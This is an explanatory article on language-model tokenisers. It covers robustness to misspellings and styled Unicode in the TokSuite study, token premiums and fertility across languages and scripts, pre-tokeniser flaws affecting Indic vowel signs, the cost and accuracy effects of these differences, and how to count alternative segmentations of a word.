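Misspelling a word can produce tokens that have little to do with it. One way to measure the change is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens two segmentations share divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. The four-merge tokeniser splits "lowest" into "low" and "est", and "lowst" into "low", "s" and "t". They share one of four distinct tokens, so the overlap is 0.25.

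*SuTRA* (2026), which proposes a tokeniser for Indian languages, applied this measure to 10,000 words from each of three languages after small changes to their spelling or endings. With ordinary BPE, the average overlap was 0.39 for Hindi, 0.31 for Marathi and 0.32 for Gujarati. A low overlap does not prove that a model misunderstands the word. Testing that requires giving a model both versions and comparing its answers.

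### Fourteen models for fourteen tokenisers

Comparing finished models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, reveals little about the effects of their tokenisers, because the models also differ in size, training text and much else. For TokSuite, released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenisers.

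Each model has the architecture of Llama 3.2 and about one billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion in each of Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models also started from the same random values, so if two vocabularies both contained the token "doctor", its initial embedding was the same in both models.

The test starts from 40 easy four-option multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is or how many legs a cow has. The researchers kept only questions that more than 70% of the models got right. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages, then wrote altered versions of each with the kinds of errors and variations that occur in their language. Two smaller sets cover school arithmetic and science, bringing the total to 4,941 items.

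The models do not write their answers. A program calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers, adjusts for their length in bytes and takes the highest as the model's choice. In most items only the question changes, and the answers stay as they were. The score for a type of change is the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on changed text) / accuracy on clean text

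A model that gets 38 clean questions right and 19 changed ones has a drop of 0.5. A negative drop means the model did better on the changed text.

The average drop across all types of change was 0.24. The table shows the spelling and character changes, with the average for all fourteen models and the results for three.

| Type of change | All models | TokenMonster | ByT5 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
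| Styled Unicode text, English | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Optional accents, other languages | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Wrong keyboard or script, other languages | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Noise, other languages | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Noise, English | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Spelling and grammar errors, other languages | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
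| Average of all eleven categories | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Styled text, such as full-width, script and double-struck letters, lowered accuracy by far the most. On the general English questions alone, the average drop was 0.59. The models got about 95% of those questions right in plain letters, so a drop of that size leaves them at roughly 39%, when guessing would give 25%.

Most of the other results fit the idea that models handle variation that was common in their training data. Writing everything in capitals lowered performance by 0.14 on average, and writing everything in lower case lowered it by 0.07. People often leave out accents online, and typing Turkish or Italian on an English keyboard lowered performance by only 0.16 and 0.18 respectively. Adding the vowel marks that Farsi writers normally omit lowered it by 0.41, even though the marks make the text less ambiguous. This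 comparison is only suggestive because the languages differ.

The drop was 0.30 for dialects of Farsi, 0.15 for Turkish and 0.12 for Italian. Old spellings of English words, such as "capitall", led to a drop of 0.20. Most tokenisers split that word into "capit" and "all", while XGLM's splits it into "capital" and "l". A large vocabulary did not help with this kind of variety. Models with more than 150,000 vocabulary entries had an average drop of 0.13, about the same as those with around 32,000.

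Look-alike letters from other alphabets caused a surprisingly small average drop of 0.11. The drop was largest, at 0.28, for the tokeniser of Aya, a multilingual model. Invisible "zero-width" characters made no difference on average in Chinese but caused a drop of 0.24 in Farsi, where some of them are properly used to control how letters join.

"Noise" covers typing errors, missing letters, misplaced spaces and errors from scanning printed pages. One misplaced space can change several tokens at once. For example, if the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") is written as "güns ayısı", the Llama 3.2 tokeniser splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which leaves neither original word intact.

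The drop was larger in the other languages (0.21) than in English (0.15), partly because of one unusually hard test, in which Chinese written in Latin letters also loses its spaces. The drop on that test was 0.53. The researchers tested keyboard slips in all five languages, and the drop was 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. On this test, Turkish and Farsi still had larger drops than English, but Italian didn't.

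Some misspellings led to wrong answers without splitting a word into more tokens. When the researchers changed "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days, six of the fourteen models got it wrong, although both words are single tokens. These models received a common token with the wrong meaning and, unlike a human reader, did not correct for it. In Turkish, a misspelling can even produce a better split. Gemma 2's tokeniser splits the correct "saatteki" ("in the hour") into "sa", "atte" and "ki", but the misspelt "saatdeki" into "saat", "de" and "ki", which are meaningful parts of the word.

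### TokenMonster and ByT5

TokenMonster, an independent developer's tokeniser with 32,000 entries, all learned from English, had the smallest average drop. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helped. It has one form for "hello" with or without a space, and it converts capitals to lower-case letters, so a word is more likely to become the same tokens each time. Its accuracy rose slightly on text all in capitals.

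But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean text, 76% against an average of 84%. A relative measure makes a model like that look better, because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Combining each model's clean accuracy with its average drop gives a rough accuracy on changed text of about 63% for TokenMonster, 64% for the average model and 67% for XGLM. The calculation mixes averages with different weights, but it suggests that TokenMonster's model lost a smaller share of its accuracy without answering more of the changed questions correctly than average.

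ByT5's tokeniser has only 259 entries and does not depend on which words are frequent. It encodes "doctor" and "doctro" as the same six tokens with the last two swapped, whereas most other tokenisers split the misspelling into new pieces. In English, its drop was 0.06 for spelling errors and zero for grammatical ones. However, it needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while most of the others need fewer than 1.5.

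Splitting text into bytes did not help with styled letters. The double-struck 𝕝 is encoded as F0 9D 95 9D and shares no bytes with the ordinary l. Like the others, ByT5's model had to learn the connection between the two letters from training text, and its drop of 0.53 was exactly average.

### What normalisation can repair

XGLM's drop of only 0.11 on styled text is the largest advantage any tokeniser had in the study. This is because its normaliser uses NFKC to replace special characters with plainer ones. The full-width "Ｐｙｔｈｏｎ", the double-struck "ℙ𝕪𝕥𝕙𝕠𝕟" and plain "Python" all become the same six letters and therefore the same tokens, so the model doesn't have to learn that they are related.

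The other Unicode forms, NFC and NFD, would not have this effect, because they only change whether an accent is joined to its letter and so leave a double-struck letter unchanged. Qwen 3 applies NFC, and its drop on styled text was 0.57.

NFKC does not undo every kind of styling. It turns a letter in a circle into a plain letter, but it turns a letter in brackets, such as ⒫, into three characters, "(p)". That may be why XGLM did worse on enclosed letters (0.19) than on script letters (0.02). NFKC also cannot remove marks added to ordinary letters, such as a line through each one, or turn upside-down text the right way up. On a set of such changes, which also included spaces or hyphens between the letters, XGLM had the largest average drop of all fourteen models, at 0.53. Its drop on upside-down text alone was 0.87.

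NFKC doesn't replace a Cyrillic о with a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as letters of different alphabets. XGLM dropped by only 0.03 on look-alikes, but so did Phi-3, which does no Unicode normalisation, so the normaliser probably doesn't explain the small drop. A developer could add a table of look-alikes to the normaliser, but it would have to leave real Russian text unchanged.

The other drawback is that XGLM permanently loses the styling, so it can't reproduce a styled name or explain which letters a user has decorated. This hardly matters for a search engine, but it might for a program that edits text or formulas. A developer can avoid the loss by normalising only a copy of the text for a specific purpose, such as checking it with a filter.

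### How much depends on the tokeniser

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the design of the tokeniser matters more for robustness than the model's size or the length of its training. Their own figures support this for styled text, but less so for typing errors. They trained the model with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser at three sizes:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Average drop | English noise | Styled text |
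|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 78% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 87% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 93% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

The drop for English noise more than halved from the smallest model to the largest, but the drop for styled text did not shrink. A larger model may make better use of the misspellings in its training text, but styled text is probably too rare there for size to help.

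The researchers also tested twenty public models, most of which had far more training. Their average drop was 0.16, and only 0.06 for English noise. Some of these models use the same tokenisers as the TokSuite models, which allows a rough comparison:

| Tokeniser | TokSuite model, average drop | Public model, average drop | TokSuite model, styled text | Public model, styled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
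| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (8 billion parameters) | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.13 (9 billion) | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 (1 billion) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvement modest. For Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, though, the average drop is at most half that of the comparison model with the same tokeniser. Something other than the tokeniser clearly reduced the drop, but the models differ in size, training text and training methods, and the table can't show which of these was responsible. Even so, styled text remained the hardest category, with an average drop of 0.46 across the twenty public models.

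*LiteToken* (2026) later tested misspellings and also found small effects in larger models. The experiment changed words so that the tokeniser would produce a rare token. "Assembly", normally one token, became "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and "sembly". On questions with such errors, performance fell by 1.78% for Qwen 3 8B and 0.98% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Neither study tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

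The ranking of the fourteen tokenisers also needs some caution. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 model three times from different random starting values and got average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. All the tokenisers except TokenMonster lie between 0.22 and 0.27, so most differences in the overall ranking are hardly larger than the difference between two runs with the same tokeniser. TokenMonster's lead and XGLM's result on styled text are well outside that range.

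Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text varied. ByT5's 100 billion tokens came to 100 gigabytes, and XGLM's to 477. To check whether this mattered, the researchers retrained four models on identical text. Their average drops were 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 before. Comma, a tokeniser with 64,000 entries, had previously had the smallest drop of the four, at 0.22, but was now level with Gemma 2 at 0.24. The amount of text evidently doesn't explain the overall size of the drops, but it may explain some of the small differences between tokenisers. The four models did not include ByT5 or TokenMonster, which had been trained on the least text.

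It is also hard to tell which feature of a tokeniser is responsible. The fourteen tokenisers differ in method, vocabulary size, normalisation, pre-tokenisation and training text. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models also differ in size, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table. They range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

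Lopardo and colleagues gave the TokSuite models many other tests, and the best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average across the five languages. Vocabulary size did not explain the gap well, since XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 all have about 250,000 entries but were spread across the ranking. The researchers also tried 29 measures of a tokeniser, such as how many tokens it needs, and none reliably predicted how good the model would be.

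Training new tokenisers that differ in fewer respects gives cleaner comparisons. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 54 tokenisers, some using NFC, some NFD and some no normalisation. They then measured how well otherwise identical models of 1.27 billion parameters predicted ordinary text in 31 languages. In every language, changing the tokeniser affected the result more than changing the random start did. No single tokeniser was best, since 16 of them each came first in at least one language. The experiment did not measure how the models coped with misspellings.

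TokSuite is limited by its questions, which are deliberately easy and include only 40 basic ones per language, so each basic question is worth 2.5 percentage points. All fourteen models are base models that choose between given answers. A chat model that writes its own answer could ask what a garbled word means or work it out before answering. A harder task, however, might leave less room for error. The overall average of 0.24 also includes changes largely unrelated to variant spellings, such as chemical diagrams and formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX.

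### When the spelling matters

TokSuite counts any effect of spelling on the answer as a failure. That makes sense for a question about the capital of France, but not for every task. If one letter uses "learned" and another uses "learnt", the difference is a clue to whether the same person wrote both. Wegmann and colleagues therefore tested both tasks in which a model should ignore such differences and tasks in which it should use them.

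The researchers trained small BERT models, which analyse text instead of continuing it. Each had 110 million parameters, and the models differed only in their BPE tokenisers. The researchers tested them on two kinds of task. The first depended on meaning, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether two questions ask the same thing. These tasks used the original English texts, a version with artificial typing errors and a version rewritten by rules into dialects such as Indian English and Appalachian English. The second kind depended on form. The models had to identify whether two texts have the same author, whether the author changes between paragraphs, which dialect or type of text a passage is, and which errors a learner has made.

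| Vocabulary size | Meaning, original | Meaning, typing errors | Meaning, dialect | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 61.9 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 63.6 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 |

The scores are averages on a scale of 100. The smallest vocabulary was the worst in every column except typing errors, where it was the best. With only 500 entries, the tokeniser cuts nearly every word into short pieces, so a swapped letter changes the tokens less. It had no such advantage for dialect, perhaps because the rules mainly changed grammar and added or removed whole words. For tasks about form, the best vocabulary size was 64,000, which is large enough for variants such as "jumper" and "teh" to have their own tokens.

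The text used to train the tokeniser also affected performance on tasks about form. A tokeniser trained on Twitter keeps "lmao" as one token, while one trained on Wikipedia splits it into three. In the test of whether two texts had the same author, the model with the Twitter tokeniser was right 83.4% of the time and the one with the Wikipedia tokeniser 81.8%. The two models performed almost equally on tasks about meaning.

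Wegmann and colleagues found the widest range of results when they varied the pre-tokeniser, and they advise developers to pay most attention to it. But most of that range comes from the model with no pre-tokeniser, which scored 68.3 on meaning, against 76.6 with GPT-2's rules. GPT-2's rules scored only 0.6 points higher than Llama 3's on meaning, and 0.2 points lower on form. With one small model per setting, gaps of that size could easily be chance. There is more convincing evidence for the larger pattern that the vocabulary that works best with typing errors is the worst for telling writers apart.

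A model that writes text also has to keep its spelling consistent, since a reader expects "colour" to go with "centre" and not with "center". In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) found that the training texts they examined were mostly consistent. With real words, a large version of T5 tended to favour British spellings after an earlier one, but it did not do the same with invented words that followed British or American patterns. GPT-2 had similar limits. T5 had apparently learned which familiar spellings occur together, but not the letter patterns that a person would notice.

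## Why some languages and scripts need more tokens

Most tokenisers need fewer tokens for English than for the same text in another language. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research gave an example in September 2026. One sentence takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia. Researchers call the ratio a token premium:

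premium(L) = tokens in language L / tokens in the English version

The premium for this sentence is 26 / 13 = 2 in Malayalam and 78 / 13 = 6 in Amharic. The coalition found that token counts across 200 languages differed by up to 17 times in one model, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026).

The other common measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

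fertility(L) = tokens in language L / words in language L

Fertility is easy to calculate but can mislead, because languages put different amounts of meaning into a word. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, cite Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, which has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". Suppose a tokeniser splits that word into 12 tokens and gives each of the six English words one token. The fertilities are 12 and 1, but the premium is only 12 / 6 = 2. The two measures are related by

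premium(L) = fertility(L) / fertility(English) × words in L / words in English

Dividing a language's fertility (its average number of tokens per word) by that of English ignores how many words each language needs to say the same thing. The result is too high for a language that uses fewer words than English. For Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, the result also depends on how the researcher divides the text into words.

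### Premiums since 2023

Petrov and colleagues reported in *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (2023) that GPT-4's tokeniser at the time used 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. In the worst cases they found, one language needed 15 times as many tokens as another.

Newer tokenisers have closed some of these gaps. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) tested 11 tokenisers on FLORES, a collection of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. The table compares the fertility of four languages or scripts with that of English.

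| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

No African language needed as few tokens as English on any of the 11 tokenisers. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 comparison by the software company Playcode, found that OpenAI still used the GPT-4o and GPT-5 tokeniser to bill for GPT-5.6 Sol.

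The premiums for European languages are smaller but have not disappeared. For *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent 3,000 sentences to twelve of the newest models from nine developers and counted the tokens billed for each model. Swedish needed between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish up to twice as many. Silfverström's company sells software in these languages, but the method is simple. It counts tokens over whole texts, so word length does not distort the result.

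### Characters spread over several tokens

The same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others. Arnett and colleagues report "byte premiums" of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, another language of Myanmar. A model that processes text as single bytes, such as ByT5, needs more tokens in exactly these proportions, so abandoning subwords does not equalise token counts across languages.

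Byte-level BPE makes up for a long encoding only if it has learned to merge the bytes. The Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam") has three characters and nine bytes:

| Character | Bytes |
|---|---|
| ሰ | E1 88 B0 |
| ላ | E1 88 8B |
| ም | E1 88 9D |

All three characters in the greeting start with the bytes E1 88, so a tokeniser trained on little Amharic may learn only the merge of those two bytes. It would then split the greeting into six tokens, two for each character. Neither token is enough to identify a letter, because 64 code points begin with E1 88, and a final byte such as B0 also ends characters in many other scripts. The model has to combine the two tokens in its hidden states before it can start assembling the word.

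Writing is also harder, because the model has to produce both of the character's tokens correctly. If it follows E1 88 with a token that cannot complete the character, the bytes are not valid UTF-8, and most programs show a replacement sign such as �. The same can happen if the answer reaches its length limit in the middle of a character. According to an explainer from the University of New Mexico, uncommon characters take two to three tokens each.

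Bytes per character do not explain the whole difference between scripts. N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and related West African languages, uses two bytes per letter, one fewer than Amharic. Yet its relative fertility on GPT-5's tokeniser is higher, at 8.92 against 7.36. Bambara in Latin letters scores only 1.98. Somide attributes this to all the vocabularies containing few N'Ko pieces, which would also explain the nearly identical results in the last row of the table.

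### The share of the training text

A language that makes up little of the tokeniser's training text gets few pieces in the vocabulary. In Silfverström's example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 treats "meeting" as a single token but splits the Swedish "mötet" into "mö" and "tet". The Swedish word is hardly more complicated, but it evidently did not appear often enough in the training text to get its own token.

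Developers can therefore reduce the number of tokens a language needs per word by training the tokeniser on more text in that language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a tokeniser adapted to eight Indian languages. It needs 2.18 tokens per word on average, compared with 3.55 for the tokeniser it was based on. Gujarati improved most, from 3.61 to 1.91. Such improvements do not always require a bigger vocabulary. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokeniser that needs 2.84 tokens per word across eleven South Asian languages, while an existing tokeniser with a vocabulary of the same size needs 4.87.

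Text in other languages can also help. Asturian, a small language in northern Spain, is missing from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used for training, but according to IT之家 it benefits from its Latin letters and its similarity to languages such as Italian. In *Inherited Weights*, Camara (2026) found that a vocabulary built from Portuguese lowered the premiums of two South American languages, Guarani and Quechua, by about 24% compared with the global tokenisers in the test, although neither language is related to Portuguese.

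### Word structure and spaces

Some languages build long words out of many parts. In Tamil, for example, a writer can attach several endings to one stem, which produces many different words, most of them rare. The tokeniser in *BHARATI* (2026), designed for Indian languages, averages 1.04 tokens per Hindi word and 2.62 per Tamil word. But the longer words also express more, as in the Inuktitut example, so a Tamil text does not necessarily need two and a half times as many tokens as its Hindi translation.

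Splitting at spaces has the opposite effect. It puts languages with many short words at a disadvantage, because a text then needs at least as many tokens as it has words. "They wanted to catch a walrus" needs at least six tokens, however large the vocabulary, while the Inuktitut word could in principle take one.

In some scripts, the pre-tokeniser also cuts inside words. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, came across this while building an English–Nepali tokeniser that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed they had trained it on too little Nepali, but retraining it with more did not change the number, and adding still more did not help either.

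The cause was a rule inherited from GPT-2, which defines a word as a run of characters that Unicode classes as letters. Nepali writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as "marks". The rule therefore splits the word "nepālī" into six chunks, n · e · p · ā · l · ī, and BPE cannot join them again. For any text s,

tokens(s) ≥ chunks(s)

This gives a minimum fertility that anyone can calculate without training a tokeniser. For Nepali, the minimum is 4.67 tokens per word under the old rule and 1.14 under a rule that treats marks as parts of words.

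Regmi and colleagues then varied the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%. Fertility changed by only 1.7% with the old rule, but by 33.9% with the corrected one. They also trained pairs of tokenisers for five languages. The two tokenisers in each pair differed only in which rule they used. Both had a vocabulary size of 65,536 and were trained on the same text, half of it in the language concerned.

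| Language | Minimum, old rule | Measured, old rule | Measured, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

With the old rule, every tokeniser came within 2.2% of its minimum, so more text could hardly have improved it. The correction raised English fertility by about 2%, because whole words from the other language took up some of the vocabulary.

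GPT-4o's tokeniser has the corrected rule and uses 2.32 tokens per Nepali word, a third of GPT-4's 6.98. But the old rule is still common in open models. Regmi and colleagues checked 1,345 of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face and found it in 63.3% of them. Correcting the rule is not always enough. DeepSeek-V3 handles marks correctly but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which the researchers attribute to a lack of text in the Nepali script.

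### Unequal premiums from equal training text

The languages in a multilingual tokeniser share one vocabulary, so space used for one language leaves less for the others. To see what happens without this constraint, Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language. They covered 97 languages, with 300 megabytes of text for each, and used BPE and Unigram with a range of vocabulary sizes. They then counted the tokens each tokeniser needed for the FLORES sentences in its language.

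Token counts still varied widely across languages with both methods. BPE needed somewhat fewer tokens than Unigram, and its counts varied slightly less. Giving more training text to languages that need more bytes for the same content had no measurable effect.

The researchers looked for features associated with high token counts in tokenisers with 65,536 entries. The overlap between tokens in the training and test texts explained 24% of the variation in counts, average token length explained 17%, and the proportion of spaces in the text explained 16%. Together the three features explained only 30%, because they account for some of the same variation.

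Because a correlation does not show that changing the training text would lower token counts, Arnett and colleagues tested this directly. They took seven languages with especially high counts, including Burmese, Khmer and Japanese, and trained new tokenisers on text that had an English translation. This was meant to remove differences in the subject and quality of the training text. The counts fell by only about 1%. The training text may have seemed important partly because their measure of overlap also depends on how varied the tokens are.

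A larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in every language but did not significantly reduce the differences between them. What did help was a different vocabulary size for each language. The researchers fitted a curve to each language's results, a power law, which in its simplest form is

T = a · V^(−b)

where T is the number of tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and a and b are constants for that language. With the curve, they could work out the vocabulary size at which each language would need about 56,000 tokens for the test text. For illustration, suppose b is 0.2 and a language needs 20% more tokens than the target with 32,768 entries. The vocabulary then has to grow by a factor of 1.2^(1/0.2), or about 2.5, to roughly 82,000 entries. Tokenisers trained at the calculated sizes differed much less in their token counts than tokenisers of equal size.

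The other successful remedy was to let tokens cross spaces, so a frequent pair such as "of the" can become a single token. These "superword" tokenisers produced fewer tokens on average at every vocabulary size tested, and token counts differed less between languages. Arnett and colleagues estimate that combining them with a separate vocabulary size for each language would reduce the differences further, but they did not train that combination.

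Some inequality remained after either remedy because languages still differed in the length of their translations and in the number of bytes per character. A new encoding that gives every character the same number of units could remove the byte difference, but not the difference in translation length.

These remedies are also harder to apply to a model that handles many languages. Petrov and colleagues proposed training a separate tokeniser for each language and combining the vocabularies. The results for the single-language tokenisers suggest that this would work only if some languages got far more entries than others. The combined vocabulary also soon becomes very large. Hugging Face's *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* gives the example of 4,000 tokens for each of 340 languages, which comes to 1.36 million entries. At 2,000 numbers per embedding, the embedding table alone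 would hold 2.7 billion numbers, more than the whole model in Gigant and colleagues' experiments.

MYTE, a 2024 method that Arnett and colleagues describe, avoids a large vocabulary by giving short byte codes to meaningful parts of words. It greatly reduces the premiums, but it first needs a list of word parts.

### Price, speed and context

When companies charge by the token, a text that needs twice as many tokens in one language as in another costs twice as much. Ahia and colleagues (2023) found in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that speakers of many languages paid more and got worse results, and that they often lived in regions where the services were already less affordable.

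Somide calculates the bill for an assistant that receives a million requests a month, with 1,000 words in each request and each answer. At GPT-5 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the assistant would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic bill would be $49,500 on Gemma 4, partly because its tokeniser needs about a third as many tokens and partly because each token is cheaper.

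The calculation assumes that people use the same number of words in both languages. If an Amharic conversation needed only three-quarters as many words as the English one, the GPT-5 bill would be about $1 million, or 5.5 times the English one instead of 7.4. That would still be close to the premium of six in the coalition's example.

Answers also take longer to generate. At the same number of tokens per second, an answer of 78 tokens takes six times as long as one of 13. Reading a prompt is faster because the model can process all its tokens together, but more tokens still require more computation. Attention needs 91 weights for 13 tokens and 3,081 for 78.

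A premium also means that less text fits in a model's context window, the most it can take into account at once. By Somide's figures, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words on GPT-5's tokeniser, but only 14,000 Amharic ones. An Indian investor quoted by IT之家 gives the example of a tutor that needs to remember a pupil's past mistakes and lessons. In a language with a high premium, this history soon fills the window, and the teaching suffers.

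Training also costs more. If the same text takes twice as many tokens, training a model of the same size on it should cost roughly twice as much. *The Token Tax* (2026) gives a fourfold increase, which is correct for the attention weights within one long text. But the other calculations in each layer only double, and developers usually train on passages with a fixed number of tokens.

### Accuracy

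*The Token Tax* also tested whether models do worse in languages with high fertility. Ten models answered questions from AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in five subjects, in 16 African languages. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy for every model and in every subject. Models that reason before they answer, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, did better than the others in every language and narrowed the gap with English, but did not close it. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the gap may have changed.

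*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenisers in 15 languages by the share of words that each tokeniser keeps as a single token. On exam questions translated into several languages, models scored higher in languages where this share was larger. The estimated effect was more than 18 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For English, however, Chiu found that none of the six measures tested predicted scores once model size was taken into account. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier experiments on English in which models did not improve when the tokeniser needed fewer tokens. They suggest English may be a special case because it already needs very few tokens, which leaves little to gain. Languages that need many more might benefit from a better tokeniser.

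But a lack of training data could also explain the link between fertility and accuracy. Languages with high fertility tend to have little text online, and a model trained on little Amharic text would probably answer badly in Amharic even with a perfect tokeniser. The AfriMMLU correlation does not distinguish between the two explanations.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate fertility from the amount of training text for a different property of models. It compared the strength and orientation of a direction in the hidden states, one associated with the model's role as an assistant, across 30 languages. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted both, even after controlling for the number of tokens per character. In a 26-language version of the analysis that controlled for the share of web text, fertility had no significant link with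 the direction's strength and only a small one with its orientation. The study did not measure accuracy, but it supports the suspicion that fertility is partly a proxy for the amount of training text.

The TokSuite models all trained on the same mix of languages, and no measure of their tokenisers reliably predicted their scores. This result fits the earlier evidence, so comparisons between languages probably exaggerate how much accuracy depends on the tokeniser.

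Regmi and colleagues provide better evidence that the tokeniser itself has some effect. They trained three small models, each with 268 million parameters, that differed only in their tokenisers. With equal computation, the model with the corrected rule for vowel signs predicted new Nepali text better than the one with the old rule, scoring 4.43% lower in bits per byte. This measure averages the prediction penalty over bytes instead of tokens, which makes the comparison between tokenisers fair.

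The corrected model stayed ahead even when the model using the old rule was trained on the same amount of text with 1.59 times the computation. Seeing more text, because each Nepali word took fewer tokens, could therefore explain only part of that advantage. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they answered questions correctly, and it covered one language at one small model size. The 4.43% improvement is also modest, given that the old rule used about three times as many tokens per Nepali word.

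## When the same text is cut differently

A misspelling changes both the text and its tokens, so researchers who test a model on misspellings cannot tell how much of the damage comes from the tokens alone. They can separate the two effects by keeping the text the same and splitting it into different tokens, for example "lo", "w" and "est" instead of "low" and "est". Any change in the model's answer must then come from where the text was split.

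Users of commercial chatbots cannot normally run this test, because they send text and the company's tokeniser cuts it. With an open model, researchers can skip the tokeniser and enter token numbers directly. Alternative segmentations also occur outside experiments. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that developers sometimes remove or replace vocabulary entries after training, so the model receives familiar words in unfamiliar pieces. Models also occasionally generate alternative segmentations themselves.

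### Counting segmentations

The small BPE example has ten pieces that fit into "lowest": l, o, w, e, s, t, es, est, lo and low. "Low" can be built from them in three ways, and so can "est". No piece contains both the w and the e, so any way of building "low" can be combined with any way of building "est". This gives 3 × 3 = 9 segmentations, one of which is canonical.

| Tokens | Segmentations of "lowest" |
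|---|---|
| 2 | low · est (canonical) |
| 3 | low · es · t, lo · w · est |
| 4 | low · e · s · t, lo · w · es · t, l · o · w · est |
| 5 | lo · w · e · s · t, l · o · w · es · t |
| 6 | l · o · w · e · s · t |

For a longer text, a program can count backwards from the end. Let W(i) be the number of ways to cut whatever comes after the first i letters. At the end of the text W is 1, and everywhere else

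W(i) = Σ W(j)

where j runs over the positions at which a piece that starts right after letter i can end. In "lowest", W(6), W(5) and W(4) are all 1. W(3) is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because the next piece can be e, es or est. W(2) and W(1) are also 3, and W(0) is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, because the first piece can be l, lo or low.

The same numbers can be used to draw a segmentation at random. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) pick each next piece with probability W(j) / W(i), and they prove that this makes every segmentation equally likely. Their program splits each canonical token separately, so it can add cuts but never remove them. If BPE splits "hugs" into "hu" and "gs", the program can produce "h", "u" and "gs" but not "hug" and "s".

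The number of ways to cut a text into tokens grows exponentially with the text's length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 allows 52 ways to cut the word "Tokens". The paper's abstract can be cut in more than 10^267 ways.

### The probability of a text

A language model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, not to texts. The probability of a text is therefore a sum over all its segmentations v:

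P(text) = Σ P(v)

P(v) = p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × … × p(vₙ | v₁, …, vₙ₋₁)

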